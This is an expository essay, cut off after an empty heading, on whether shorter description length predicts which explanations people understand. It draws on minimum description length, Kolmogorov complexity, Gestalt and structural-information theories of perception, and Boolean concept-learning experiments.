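# Does shorter description length predict which explanations people understand?

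## The claim and what would test it

The description length of a thing is the number of symbols or bits it takes to state it in a given coding language, which is a set of basic symbols and rules for combining them. Psychologists have used description length for decades to predict what people see, learn and remember. Researchers who explain machine-learning systems use it too, often to decide which of several explanations a person will find easiest. Both uses rest on the claim that, of two equally accurate explanations, people will understand the shorter one better.

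Suppose three switches, A, B and C, control a lamp, and each can be up or down, which makes eight settings. One explanation of the lamp lists the four settings that light it: all three switches up, only A and B up, only A and C up, and only A up. Another is "the lamp lights when A is up". Both are right about all eight settings, and the second is plainly easier to remember and use. It is much less obvious that shorter explanations are easier in general. Now suppose the lamp lights whenever an odd number of switches are up. In English, that rule is only a few words longer than "the lamp lights when A is up". In a language that can only join statements about single switches with "and", "or" and "not", its shortest version contains ten mentions of a switch, compared with one for the rule about A. So whether the odd-number rule is nearly as simple as the rule about A or ten times as complex depends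 on the language used to measure it.

### A substitute for testing people

In explainable AI, the field that builds human-readable accounts of what machine-learning systems do, the claim saves labour because counting symbols takes far less time and money than running experiments with people. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications that had proposed automatic measures of explanation quality and sorted the measures into 41 groups. They call brevity "parsimony" and describe it as "one of the most prevalent proxies" for interpretability. The group of measures that record only an explanation's size draws on 51 publications, more than all but two of the other groups. Researchers measure size by the nodes or depth of a decision tree, the rules in a rule set, the words or sentences of a text, or, for any kind of explanation, the bytes of the stored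 file. The usual justification is that people have limited mental capacity and a short explanation overloads it less.

Dembinsky and colleagues treat the count as a proxy and hold that only tests with people can establish whether an explanation is interpretable. Billa et al. (2026) rely on counts more heavily in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. They regard human evaluations as nearly impossible to standardise across different kinds of model, so they count the nodes of trees and the non-zero coefficients of linear models, and treat these counts as bounds on "the cognitive effort required to understand the models". In linguistics, *An Efficient Communication Analysis of Modal Typology* similarly equates the complexity of a word's meaning with the length of the shortest logical formula that expresses it.

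### Description length, made exact

The mathematics behind these counts began as a theory of learning from data. Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, introduces it with three sequences of 10,000 binary digits. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line program with a loop can print. The second records tosses of a fair coin. With very high probability, no program that prints it is much shorter than the sequence itself, because the program can do little except list the digits. The third falls in between because its only regularity is statistical, with about four 0s for every 1.

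Minimum description length (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, turns this into a rule for choosing between models. Among the candidate models H for some data D, choose the one that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H),

in which the first term counts the bits needed to state the model, and the second counts the bits needed to record the data once the model is available. For a model that assigns probabilities, L(D|H) equals −log₂ P(D|H), so data that the model makes likely are cheap to record. Take the third sequence and suppose that it has exactly 8,000 0s and 2,000 1s. Under the model "each digit is a 1 with probability one fifth", every 0 costs about 0.32 bits and every 1 about 2.32, which comes to some 7,220 bits. Under the fair-coin model every digit costs one bit, 10,000 in all. A model that quoted the whole sequence would bring L(D|H) down to zero and push L(H) up to 10,000. MDL picks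 the one-fifth model, since stating it takes far fewer than the 2,780 bits it saves.

To a statistician, the shortest description of the data is the best explanation because it captures the regularity and ignores the noise, so it should predict new data well. This argument doesn't depend on whether people understand the explanation. The title of *Compression is Comprehension, and the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Digital Computation* (2019) sums up the further claim that the shortest explanation is also the one people understand best.

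MDL leaves open how to measure L(H). As Grünwald warns, the same hypothesis can be very long under one code and quite short under another, which threatens to make the whole procedure arbitrary. Kolmogorov complexity goes some way to meeting the difficulty by taking the coding language to be a general-purpose programming language. The complexity of an object x is the length of the shortest program p that makes a universal computer U, one able to run any program, print x and stop:

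K_U(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }.

No algorithm can compute K for every object, although any program that prints x gives an upper bound. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each arrived at the idea in the 1960s, and each also found the result that makes it respectable, the invariance theorem. For any two universal languages U and V there is a constant c such that, for every x,

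|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

The proof starts with the shortest program for x in language V and puts an interpreter for V, written in language U, in front of it. The result is a program in U that prints x, so K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with U and V swapped. In *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?*, Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004) read the constant as the length of an interpreter, which does not depend on x.

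### Why the theorem does not help with short explanations

The constant hardly matters for a long enough object. Kolmogorov (1968), in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, supposed that reasonable choices of language would give estimates differing by hundreds of bits, which is negligible for the text of *War and Peace*. But he thought it meaningless to ask how much information the short sequence 0110 conveys about 1100.

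Explanations that people read are much closer in length to the four digits than to the novel. "The lamp lights when A is up" has 28 characters, or 224 bits at eight bits each, so a constant of a few hundred bits can exceed the entire explanation. Comparisons are affected more, because the constant enters twice. If one explanation is shorter than another in language U, the theorem guarantees the same ranking in language V only when the difference is greater than 2c. If c is 300 bits, the difference must exceed 600 bits, which is longer than most rules anyone would show to a user.

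Psychologists ran into this problem when they tried to apply Kolmogorov complexity to the short sequences they use in experiments. *LT^2C^2* (2013) points out that every sequence has minimal complexity on some machine. File-compression software, the usual practical substitute, also works poorly on sequences this short. *Algorithmic Complexity for Short Binary Strings Applied to Psychology* (2011) reports that common compressors assign a complexity above 40 to strings of one or two symbols. Gauvrit, Singmann and colleagues (2014), in *Algorithmic complexity for psychology*, note that different machines can rank short strings in different orders, and that no machine is the objective default. They therefore averaged over machines, running more than nine trillion small Turing machines (idealised computers), recording how often each string came out, and counting a string as simple if many machines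 produced it. This removes the arbitrary choice of a single machine, but it gives no reason to think that the average small Turing machine resembles a person.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2003), in *Probability, algorithmic complexity, and subjective randomness*, looked for a machine whose measure of simplicity matches people's. Twenty students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology saw 128 sequences of eight heads and tails and judged whether each came from a fair coin or from a more regular process. A model that recognised only repeating patterns correlated at 0.69 with their answers. Adding mirror symmetry raised the correlation to 0.79, and adding exact duplication of a half raised it to 0.83. All three models are much less powerful than a universal computer. Judging randomness differs from understanding an explanation, but the experiment provides a way to measure how well a coding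 language matches people's judgements.

### Code, display and mind

The invariance theorem concerns the shortest possible code for the data, but researchers who score explanations count the nodes or words displayed. The claim is about a third quantity, the length of the explanation as the reader's mind encodes it, which nobody can determine just by looking at the displayed explanation.

The digits of π show how much the length of the shortest code can differ from the amount a reader has to remember. The shortest code for the first million digits is tiny, because a short program can compute them from an infinite series. The program's length is fixed except for the few bits that specify how many digits to print. The printed digits fill hundreds of pages, and a reader who does not recognise them finds no pattern and can only memorise them one at a time. A reader who knows what π is and sees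 the phrase "the first million digits of π" only has to remember those few words.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum use a smaller version. They write T for an odd digit and H for an even one, which turns the first ten digits of π, 3141592653, into TTHTTTHHTT. The result looks like a record of coin tosses, although a computer can generate it easily. At ten symbols the example is only suggestive, because any ordinary program for π is longer than the ten bits it would replace. For a million digits, the program would be shorter than the sequence.

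Even a reader who knows the phrase needs a long calculation to tell whether the 700,000th digit is odd. Kolmogorov acknowledged in his original paper that his measure ignores how hard a program is to run, and that some objects with very short programs would take an absurdly long computation to recover. The execution load of a description is the mental steps it requires and the memory those steps demand, and a short description can have a high load.

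Random strings show the opposite mismatch. Their Kolmogorov complexity is as high as it can be, but *The importance of the observer in science* remarks that a human observer sees just another jumble of letters. The observer has a short description of the kind of string it is and does not retain the particular string.

Defenders of the simplicity principle, the hypothesis that the mind chooses the interpretation with the shortest description, know about this gap. In *Simplicity*, Chater and Vitányi (2003) divide it into two problems. The first is representation, because what counts as short depends on how the mind represents its material, and researchers dispute how it does this. The second is search, because the mind may prefer the simplest pattern it can find but miss a simpler one.

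Length on the page is also a poor guide to how much an explanation contains. In *When More Words Say Less*, Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026) lengthened one-sentence descriptions of photographs, either by padding them with empty phrases or by adding real detail. Thirty people compared versions of matched length and preferred the detailed ones. The detailed descriptions also did better when an automatic matching score was used to pick the right photograph out of 5,000. The right one ranked about 12th on average for the detailed descriptions and 34th for the padded ones, and a gap remained after a correction for length. Asking a model to be as concise as possible made its descriptions both shorter and more specific. The human part of the study measured only which description people liked, since nobody had to use one to find a photograph, but the study does show that a word count mixes up content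 and padding.

### What counts as understanding

Comprehension here means how correctly and quickly people can use an explanation, measured by having them predict, check, apply or recall. Preference means rating or choosing one explanation as better or clearer, without any test of use. Experimenters measure comprehension in several ways, each of which misses part of it.

In many of the older experiments, people learn a category from examples and researchers count their errors. *The language of geometry*, a study of memory for spatial sequences, cites such work on Boolean complexity, the number of feature mentions in the shortest and/or/not formula for a category. But learners in these experiments have to discover the rule, and a rule that is hard to discover may be easy to follow once it is stated. Recall tests can instead overstate understanding, because a person can recite a formula without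 being able to apply it.

A simulation task comes closer to what explanations are for. The person reads the explanation and predicts what the system will output for a new input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the benefit of an explanation as

P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation).

The subtraction matters because people can often guess a sensible system's output from common sense alone. The score doesn't show whether the reader could say why the system behaves as it does or only applied the explanation mechanically. It also doesn't separate failures of understanding from faults in the explanation, since a reader who perfectly understands an inaccurate explanation will predict wrongly.

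In a checking task, the person judges whether a given output follows from the explanation, or finds an error in the system. Spotting a mistake can be easier than producing the right answer, and guessing on a yes-or-no question is right half the time. Speed is a useful measure when almost everyone answers correctly and accuracy no longer separates the explanations. But it can bias a test of this claim, because longer text takes longer to read however easy it is, so reading time alone will favour the short explanation.

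Ratings are the easiest measure to collect, but they don't show whether people can use an explanation. Shymanski et al. (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, cite an argument by Buçinca and colleagues that neither ratings nor tests of a person's mental model predict well how a person and an AI system perform together. If that is right, success in a simulation task may not carry over to real decisions either.

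### What would confirm the claim, and what would refute it

A fair test compares explanations that are equally faithful, meaning that they match what the explained system does equally accurately. Otherwise, one explanation can be shorter just because it leaves things out. An example from Dembinsky and colleagues is an explanation that names the same concept for every input, which is perfectly parsimonious but almost certainly wrong. In MDL terms, if D records a system's outputs and H is an explanation of them, L(D|H) is the length of the description needed to list what the explanation fails to predict. When faithfulness is equal, that term is roughly constant, so if the claim is right, people should do better with the explanation that has the smaller L(H).

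The experimenter also has to fix the coding language before seeing the results. Any explanation is short in some language, so a researcher who chose the language afterwards could make the description lengths fit any result. Fitting the language to people's behaviour is legitimate if description lengths in that language then predict how well people understand new material.

A correlation between length and errors is weak evidence that length itself matters. Griffiths and Tenenbaum cite Herbert Simon's 1972 observation that measures of information content inevitably correlate so highly that they are practically equivalent. Longer explanations also tend to contain more unfamiliar terms, more items to hold in mind and more steps to carry out. To learn which of these matters, researchers need to test explanations that rank differently on different measures. *XALIGN* (2026) cites one such result,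 from Isaac Lage and colleagues, in which a measure of cognitive complexity predicted people's performance better than model size alone.

The claim would gain support if, among equally faithful explanations, length in a language chosen beforehand predicted people's performance better than rival measures did. It would fail for a given task and language if people regularly did better with the longer explanation, or if explanations of the same length differed widely in difficulty and some other measure accounted for the difference. It might also hold for recall but fail for simulation. After a bad result, a defender can reply that the experimenter measured length in the wrong language and that the explanation is long in the language of the mind. That reply is worth taking seriously only if the defender can specify the mental language without looking at which explanations people found hard, because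 otherwise the claim is circular.

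## Perception, 1912–2020: do people see the simplest pattern?

Psychologists used vision as an early test of whether the mind favours short descriptions, because almost any image has many possible interpretations and people usually see only one. Twelve lines on paper can be seen as a wire cube or as a flat mosaic of triangles and four-sided shapes. If people reliably see whichever has the shorter description, in a coding language researchers chose beforehand, that supports the simplicity principle.

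### A law without a measure

The principle began as a law of Gestalt psychology, the school that Max Wertheimer, Wolfgang Köhler and Kurt Koffka built in Germany from 1912. That year, Wertheimer described displays in which people see pure motion without seeing any object move. Such effects persuaded the three that people see organised wholes from the start, rather than adding up separate sensations. They offered the law of Prägnanz, a word that suggests something sharp and clear-cut, to explain which whole people see. Koffka wrote in 1935 that "psychological organization will always be as 'good' as the prevailing conditions allow". As Van Geert and Wagemans (2023) point out in *Prägnanz in visual perception*, he left "good" undefined, though he meant it to cover regularity, symmetry and simplicity, among other properties.

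Wertheimer's law holds that people see the best overall organisation, but it doesn't define "best", so it can hardly make a wrong prediction. In a grid of dots, for example, each column might have its own colour while the dots stand closer together along the rows. Grouping by colour gives columns, grouping by closeness gives rows, and the law doesn't specify which is better. Wolfgang Metzger, a later member of the Gestalt school, listed five possible outcomes of such a conflict, which together cover nearly everything that could happen: one grouping wins outright, one wins in a slightly altered form, the two alternate, they combine into something richer, or the viewer is left with chaos.

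Köhler compared Prägnanz to the way physical systems settle into a state of least energy. The comparison didn't make the principle easier to test either, because viewers can report what they finally see but not the energy of the brain state behind it. In *A Century of Gestalt Psychology in Visual Perception*, Wagemans, Feldman and colleagues (2012) give the failure to quantify the principle as one reason the Gestalt school lost influence in the 1950s and 1960s.

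### Counting the lines in a cube

Hochberg and McAlister (1953), in *A Quantitative Approach to Figural "Goodness"*, replaced "good" with a count of the information needed to define a pattern. They proposed that people are more likely to see an organisation if it takes less information to define than the alternatives. They measured information by counting the different items a person would need to reproduce the pattern. They measured what people see by the share of viewing time that people spent seeing each interpretation of an ambiguous drawing.

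They tested the idea on four line drawings of a wire cube, seen from different directions. The solid interpretation is the same cube every time, so its description hardly changes, while the flat interpretation is a different pattern in each drawing. In an ordinary view, edges cross at two places, so the flat pattern has 16 line segments meeting at 10 points. Seen exactly along the diagonal between opposite corners, the cube becomes a regular hexagon with six spokes, which has only 12 segments and 7 points. People saw the hexagon as flat about 60% of the time and the two ordinary views as flat about 1% of the time. They saw the fourth drawing, whose flat pattern was of intermediate complexity, as flat about half the time.

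The count predicts this ranking, but there are only four drawings, and a rival theory, the likelihood principle, predicts much the same ranking. The nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz held that the visual system picks the interpretation most likely to be true. A cube produces the hexagonal drawing only if the viewer's eye lies on one particular line. An observer who judged only by probability would therefore also tend to see that drawing as a flat hexagon rather than a cube.

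Attneave (1954), in *Some Informational Aspects of Visual Perception*, took his measure of information from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, in which a message carries more information the harder it is to predict. He imagined dividing a simple picture into a grid of 4,000 cells and asking someone to guess the colour of each cell in turn. Guesses inside a patch of uniform colour are nearly always right, and the mistakes cluster at edges, especially where an edge changes direction. If the figure is symmetrical, someone who has seen one half can guess the other. Attneave equated the "good" figures of Gestalt psychology with redundant ones, in which a viewer can use some parts to predict the rest.

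Wendell Garner found a way to measure redundancy without any guessing. He counted how many different patterns result when a pattern of dots is rotated by quarter turns and reflected. A plus sign always comes out the same, so its count is one, while a lopsided scatter has a count of eight. According to Van Geert and Wagemans, people encode patterns with low counts faster, and are better at discriminating them, recognising them, reproducing them from memory and describing them in words. These results bear on comprehension more directly than the cubes do, since they measure how well people perform with a pattern. But Garner's count is also a coding language, and it misses some regularities. A small lopsided shape printed twice side by side has a count of eight, the same as a random scatter, although the repetition is easy to see.

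Both Attneave and Garner also narrowed the original idea. For the Gestalt psychologists, the whole had to be simple, even if that made some parts more elaborate. Van Geert and Wagemans connect this idea with recent work by Prasad and Bainbridge on false memories that many people share. People remember the *Star Wars* robot C-3PO as entirely golden, although he has one silver leg, an error that shortens the description. They also remember a black tip on the cartoon character Pikachu's tail, which has none. That error adds a detail, which a theory that memory only compresses doesn't predict.

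### Structural information theory

The most developed coding language for vision is structural information theory (SIT), which Emanuel Leeuwenberg began to publish in 1968. To use it, one first writes the figure as a string of symbols, with the same letter for identical elements. Someone tracing the outline of a square could write a for each side and b for each right-angled turn, which gives abababab. One then searches the string for three kinds of regularity and uses them to shorten it:

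- Iteration replaces a run of identical chunks with one chunk and a number, so that kkkk becomes 4×(k).
- Symmetry keeps the first half of a mirror-image string, and its middle if it has one, so that xyzyx becomes S((x)(y), (z)).
- Alternation takes out a chunk that keeps returning with different neighbours, so that kxkykz becomes ⟨(k)⟩/⟨(x)(y)(z)⟩.

In the later versions of the theory, a code's complexity is the number of letters left in it plus one for each bracketed chunk of more than one letter. The number of repetitions doesn't count, so forty copies of a chunk are no more complex than four. This measure differs from a count of bits, because a larger number takes more bits to write.

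Written out in full, abababab has a complexity of eight. Iteration shortens it to 4×(ab), which has a complexity of three because it contains two letters and one chunk of more than one letter. Alternation gives ⟨(a)⟩/⟨(b)(b)(b)(b)⟩, which has a complexity of five. Symmetry can cover the first seven letters and leave the last one over, as S((a)(b)(a), (b)) b, which also has a complexity of five. The iteration code is the simplest of the three, and its brackets show the organisation that people should see, which is one side and one corner, repeated four times.

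The string abcba has five letters. It contains no run of identical chunks, so iteration cannot shorten it. Alternation can use the repeated b to give a ⟨(b)⟩/⟨(c)(a)⟩, which has four letters. Symmetry gives S((a)(b), (c)), which has three, so people should see a mirrored whole.

The two strings are therefore equally complex, though one has eight letters and the other five. This result depends on having all three operations. In a language with only iteration, abababab has a complexity of three and abcba has a complexity of five. In a language that allows only a single mirror reflection of individual letters, abababab has a complexity of five and abcba has a complexity of three. Van der Helm and Leeuwenberg (1991) tried to choose the operations on formal grounds. They required that every part of a regularity show the same kind of regularity as the whole, and that the chunks of a code correspond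 to connected pieces of the pattern. They showed that only iteration, symmetry and alternation meet these criteria. Because the criteria don't depend on how people perform, they give some protection against choosing the language to fit the data.

Peter van der Helm, who has become the theory's main defender, argues in *Simplicity in perceptual organization* that the simplicity principle applies primarily to rival descriptions of one stimulus. He sees little point in comparing the string 11111111111, which is simple because all its symbols are the same, with 01, which is simple because it is short. Competing explanations of the same machine-learning system are rival descriptions of this kind, but a researcher who ranks different systems by how hard they are to explain is making the kind of comparison he doubts.

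### Shape and position

By the 1980s it was clear that a code for the objects alone was not enough. When a parallelogram in an image seems to cover part of another shape, people complete the hidden part in one way and not another. An advocate of simplicity could point out that they had chosen the simpler shape. An advocate of likelihood could answer that the rejected shape would require the edges to line up by coincidence. Each camp kept producing examples that it thought the other could not explain, and the other usually found an explanation.

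The model that van Lier, van der Helm and Leeuwenberg published in 1994 puts both considerations into one sum. The first term is the complexity of the objects, and the second is the complexity of their position, which counts the degrees of freedom that one must remove to place the objects as the image shows them. These play the same parts as the two terms of MDL, L(H) and L(D|H). Van der Helm applies the model to figures that a viewer can take either as one object or as two separate lines:

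| Figure | As one object: shape + position | As two objects: shape + position | What people see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two crossing lines | 5 + 0 = 5 | 2 + 0 = 2 | Two objects |
| T-junction | 4 + 0 = 4 | 2 + 1 = 3 | Two objects |
| Hook | 3 + 0 = 3 | 2 + 2 = 4 | One object |
| Single straight line | 1 + 0 = 1 | 2 + 3 = 5 | One object |

The shape term counts an object's line segments and angles. If the hook is one object, its shape term is three, for two segments and the angle between them. If it is two objects, its shape term is two, but its position term is also two, because the lines must meet end to end and this removes two degrees of freedom. In a T-junction, only one line has to end on the other, so the position term is one.

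The last column matches the results of a 2007 experiment in which Jacob Feldman of Rutgers University tested twelve such figures. The switch from two objects to one falls between the T-junction and the hook, as the sums predict. The model gives a degree of freedom the same weight as a line segment, but any weight between half a unit and two units would put the switch in the same place. This is better evidence than the cubes provide, although a sum with two terms no longer tests simplicity of shape on its own.

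### Simple results and the process behind them

In *The Status of the Minimum Principle in the Theoretical Analysis of Visual Perception*, Hatfield and Epstein (1985) argued that even if people always saw the interpretation that some metric scores as simplest, it would not follow that the visual system minimises anything. Theorists devised the metric, and the visual system may not use it. A visual system would produce regular percepts without comparing descriptions if it treated parallel lines in the image as parallel in the world, and did the same for right angles and straight edges.

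Defenders of SIT answer that its codes describe the outcome of perception, just as F = ma describes how a stone falls without implying that the stone multiplies. That seems right. Van der Helm observes that the number of possible interpretations grows faster than exponentially, while perceptual organisation takes between 100 and 300 milliseconds, so a visual system that checked each candidate separately could not finish in time. He has proposed a special form of parallel processing that would find the simplest code quickly. But the defence makes the principle less attractive to someone who writes explanations. If short codes merely accompany whatever makes a figure easy to see, shortening a text may not remove the real cause of its difficulty.

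Koffka had also attributed simplicity to the percept rather than to the process that produces it. On that view, a percept can be simple even if it took a lot of work to produce. Viewers never notice this work because vision does it automatically, but a person applying a written rule has to go through the steps one at a time.

### When the shortest description is the most probable

In the 1990s the long quarrel between simplicity and likelihood seemed to have a mathematical solution. Chater (1996), in *Reconciling Simplicity and Likelihood Principles in Perceptual Organization*, argued that the two principles are equivalent. The argument starts from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of an interpretation H once the viewer has the image D:

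P(H|D) = P(H) × P(D|H) / P(D).

Here P(H) is the prior, the probability of H before the image arrives, and P(D|H) is the probability that H would produce this image. Taking the negative logarithm of both sides turns the product into a sum:

−log₂ P(H|D) = −log₂ P(H) − log₂ P(D|H) + log₂ P(D).

The last term is the same for every interpretation, so it doesn't affect which one is most probable. As in MDL, the most efficient code uses about −log₂ p bits for something of probability p, so the first two terms on the right are L(H) and L(D|H). Minimizing their sum maximizes P(H|D), so the interpretation with the shortest two-part description is also the most probable.

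Invented numbers for the cubes illustrate this. Suppose a solid cube has a prior of 1/4, which takes 2 bits, and produces the hexagonal view with probability 1/16, which takes 4 more, for a total of 6 bits. A flat hexagon with spokes has a lower prior, say 1/32, but is certain to produce the drawing, so it takes 5 + 0 = 5 bits. The flat interpretation is one bit shorter, which makes it twice as probable. For an ordinary view, suppose the cube produces the drawing half the time, for a total of 3 bits, and the irregular flat pattern has a prior of 1/512, which takes 9. The solid cube is then six bits shorter, which makes it 64 times as probable.

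The step also works in reverse. If no codeword is the beginning of another, the values 2^−L, where L is each codeword's length, add up to at most one. These values can therefore serve as probabilities, and the coding language can be treated as a prior.

### Frequencies in the world

Van der Helm has objected to this reconciliation for more than twenty years. In *Dubious Claims about Simplicity and Likelihood* (2020), he accepts that both principles use the same formula but argues that Chater overlooked the difference in their inputs. The likelihood principle requires knowing how often things occur in the world, whereas the simplicity principle uses 2 to the power −C, where C is the complexity of an individual thing, which can be computed without observing any frequencies. He compares Chater's reasoning to equating F = ma with E = mc² because both have the form mX.

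The most common patterns are not always the ones with the shortest descriptions. Random clouds of dots vastly outnumber orderly patterns, so a code based on frequency gives "random cloud" a short label, but a code that must reproduce one particular cloud is long because it has to list the dots. Similarly, straight edges have shorter descriptions than curved ones, but van der Helm sees no reason to think they are more common in the world.

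The possible size of the gap depends on the world. Van der Helm relies on a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity that, roughly, limits the difference between the two code lengths to the complexity of the probability distribution. The gap is therefore small in a world with a few kinds of thing and a few different probabilities. Because object shapes are extremely diverse, he expects the complexity of a shape to be a poor guide to how common it is. He expects complexity to predict the probability of a position better, since objects can lie in only a few qualitatively different arrangements. For instance, a curved wire looks straight from very few viewpoints, and both principles count that coincidence against interpreting a straight line as a curved wire. As viewers move, they start each new glance from the conclusion of the last. Their initial preference for simple shapes fades, and the complexity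 of position, which is the more reliable guide, comes to determine what they see.

On this account, a visual system built to favor simplicity ends up accurate enough as a side effect. The argument is ingenious but has little data behind it. Van der Helm admits that nobody knows whether the world has the kind of distribution the theorem requires. He also reports contrary evidence that the visual system's sensitivity to basic features, such as line orientation, seems to follow how often those features occur in the world, as Helmholtz would have expected.

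The dispute was still going in 2020, over patterns in which parts switch between black and white. Pinna and Conti had argued in 2019 that both principles fail for such patterns, and had remarked in passing that the shortest description is also the most likely interpretation. Van der Helm replied that a description has to reproduce the colours too, so every switch adds to its length. His reply also includes a case that simplicity gets wrong. In a Glass pattern, pairs of dots line up along invisible circles and create the impression of a swirl. Simplicity predicts a stronger swirl when all the pairs are identical. People see the swirl when some pairs are black and others white, but not when every pair has one black and one white dot, even though all the pairs are then identical. Van der Helm treats simplicity as a force like gravity, which other forces can outweigh. That may be so, but unless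 the theory also specifies the other forces and their strength, it remains somewhat vague, as Prägnanz was.

Pinna and Conti replied in *On the Role of Contrast Polarity* that they had meant the equivalence to hold only for their own displays, where the two principles made the same predictions. They added that van der Helm would have done better to point out where the predictions differ.

### Equal priors over which list?

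Feldman started from a specific rule instead of a general theorem. Chater's argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, which, as Feldman (2004) notes in *Bayes and the Simplicity Principle in Perception*, guarantees that probability and complexity agree only in the limit of very large stimuli. For any one image, the constant in the invariance theorem can be large enough to undo that agreement.

Feldman's example is a pair of parallel line segments. Either they are parallel for a reason, or they are two arbitrary segments that came out parallel by accident, which happens with some small probability ε. If the viewer knows only that the segments are parallel and gives the two interpretations equal priors, the first wins whenever ε is below one, because it makes the observation certain while the second gives it probability ε. The same reasoning covers longer chains of special cases. Collinear segments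 are a special case of parallel segments, which are a special case of segments in general. Feldman proves that, with equal priors, a viewer who follows Bayes' rule always picks the most restrictive interpretation that fits the image. If each step down the chain has a one in twenty chance of happening by accident, then collinearity, two steps down, beats "no structure" by 20 × 20 = 400 to 1.

So choosing the most regular interpretation follows exactly from Bayes' rule, but this result depends on giving the interpretations equal priors. Feldman shows this by spreading the probability evenly over possible images instead. Parallel pairs are rare among all pairs of segments, so the parallel interpretation now gets a prior of only ε/(1 + ε), and the general one gets 1/(1 + ε). Multiplying each prior by the probability of the observation under that interpretation gives ε/(1 + ε) in both cases. The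 two interpretations tie whatever ε is, and the viewer has no reason to see structure anywhere. Spreading the probability evenly over images is arguably the more neutral assumption, but it is plainly false of human vision. Van der Helm points out that David MacKay's well-known argument that Bayesian inference favours simple models, even without a built-in preference for them, also needs equal priors over the models.

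Assigning equal priors to interpretations requires a list of them. Parallel segments stand out because "parallel" is on the list. If an observer's list also included "at 37 degrees to each other", the same calculation would make that angle just as striking. Feldman concludes that the rules psychologists have argued over are different choices of prior, which he pictures as points in one space. The true frequencies of things in the world are another point in that space. An observer who used those frequencies as priors would make the best possible guesses, but would have to know and store a number for every interpretation in every environment, which equal priors don't require.

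### What is left to test

Because a code and a prior are interchangeable, the claim that people see the simplest interpretation doesn't rule out any result on its own. If people see the hexagonal drawing as flat 60% of the time and solid 40%, a theorist can give the flat interpretation a codeword of 0.74 bits and the solid one a codeword of 1.32 bits. That code fits the data perfectly but doesn't predict how people will see the next drawing.

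Experiments can therefore test the choice of code. Languages that differ by a single operation can rank strings as short as abababab and abcba differently, although van der Helm thinks the choice matters little because reasonable languages rank things in about the same order. Short descriptions are also the ones that let experiments tell one code from another. For example, SIT's sums for the T-junction and the hook give predictions that data could contradict. A code that added nothing to the description length for position would predict that people see one object only in the straight line, and Feldman's data count against such a code.

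A code that works for vision need not work for explanations. People see mirror symmetry in a row of shapes almost at once and with little effort. To understand a rule about switches and lamps, they need operations such as "and", "or" and "not", and we cannot learn how hard those are from drawings of cubes.

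## Concept learning, 1961–2002: difficulty follows formula length

Many categories combine simple features with "and", "or" and "not". *The acquisition of Boolean concepts* (Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, 2013) gives the example of a "ball" in baseball, a pitch that does not enter the strike zone and that the batter does not swing at. Psychologists call these categories Boolean concepts, after the logician George Boole. They are closer to written explanations than drawings are, because a logical formula can state exactly what belongs to the category, and anyone can count the formula's length.

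### Six ways to split eight figures

In 1961 Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins published an experiment that theories of category learning still have to account for. Take eight figures that differ in shape (square or triangle), colour (black or white) and size (large or small). There are 70 ways to put four of them in group A and the other four in group B, but many of these pose the same problem with the features swapped. As Houser (2024), in *A boundedly rational model for category learning*, explains, putting all the black figures in group A has the same structure as putting all the small ones there. Only six types are structurally distinct:

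| Type | An example of group A | Splits of this type | Features on which two members differ, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | The squares | 6 | 1.33 |
| II | The black squares and the white triangles | 6 | 2.00 |
| III | The squares, with the small black triangle replacing the small white square | 24 | 1.67 |
| IV | The squares, with the large black triangle replacing the small white square | 8 | 1.50 |
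| V | The squares, with the small white triangle replacing the small white square | 24 | 1.83 |
| VI | The large black square, small white square, small black triangle and large white triangle | 2 | 2.00 |

In one version of the task, people saw the figures one at a time, guessed the group and learned from their mistakes. In two others, they saw all the figures at once, already sorted, and had to remember the groups and work out a rule for them. Some conditions used geometrical shapes and others everyday objects. According to Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, the results were much the same throughout. Type I was the easiest, followed by Type II, then Types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard, and finally Type VI. Nosofsky and Palmeri (1996), in *Learning to classify integral-dimension stimuli*, specify that this was the order when people first met each problem. Nosofsky and colleagues found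 the same order in 1994 with 120 people, although some later experiments have produced different ones.

Surprisingly, people found Type II easier than Types III, IV and V. Many theories of the time held that a learner who has attached a response to one figure tends to give the same response to similar figures, which helps when the members of a group resemble one another. But two members of a Type II group differ on average on two of the three features, as much as in Type VI and more than in Types III, IV and V. On those theories, Type II should have been harder than Types III, IV and V.

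According to *Category learning in rhesus monkeys*, Shepard and his colleagues concluded instead that people choose hypotheses and apply rules, possibly with the help of words. They also suggested that people learn which features to attend to. In the Type II example, a learner can ignore size, whereas Types III to VI require all three features. The number of relevant features therefore accounts for Type II, but it doesn't separate Type VI from Types III to V.

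Models that contain no formula can also fit these results. Nosofsky and Palmeri describe models that store every figure in memory and classify a new one by its similarity to the stored ones. Without selective attention, these models get Type II wrong, but they predict the whole order of difficulty once they can give more weight to the relevant features. Six types were too few to decide between rule-based and similarity-based theories.

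### Rules with two features

A year later Ulric Neisser and Paul Weene proposed that logical complexity makes concepts hard. They worked with two features, A and B, which allow ten kinds of rule. *Learning and transfer in hierarchically structured concept attainment tasks* (De Luna, 1971) describes how they sorted the ten into three levels. The lowest level has rules about one feature, such as "A". The middle level joins two features once, as in "A and not B". The highest level combines rules from the middle level, as in "(A and not B) or (B and not A)", meaning "either A or B, but not both". People found the rules harder at each higher level.

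Goodwin and Johnson-Laird read this as a proposal that a concept's difficulty depends on the length of its shortest Boolean description. De Luna reports a somewhat different explanation, that a learner has to master "A" and "not B" before "A and not B", and so on up the levels. Neisser and Weene's data fit both explanations, because the longer formulas contain the shorter ones as parts. De Luna cites later experiments in which people started with middle-level rules and learned them without trouble, which is evidence against a strict version of the second explanation.

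The proposal had little influence. Most research in the 1960s compared "and" with "or" and consistently found that people learn "A and B" more easily than "A or B". Both formulas mention two features, so length did not seem to explain the field's best-established finding. Psychologists then turned to other questions, such as how people judge whether something is typical of a category.

### From twelve mentions to one

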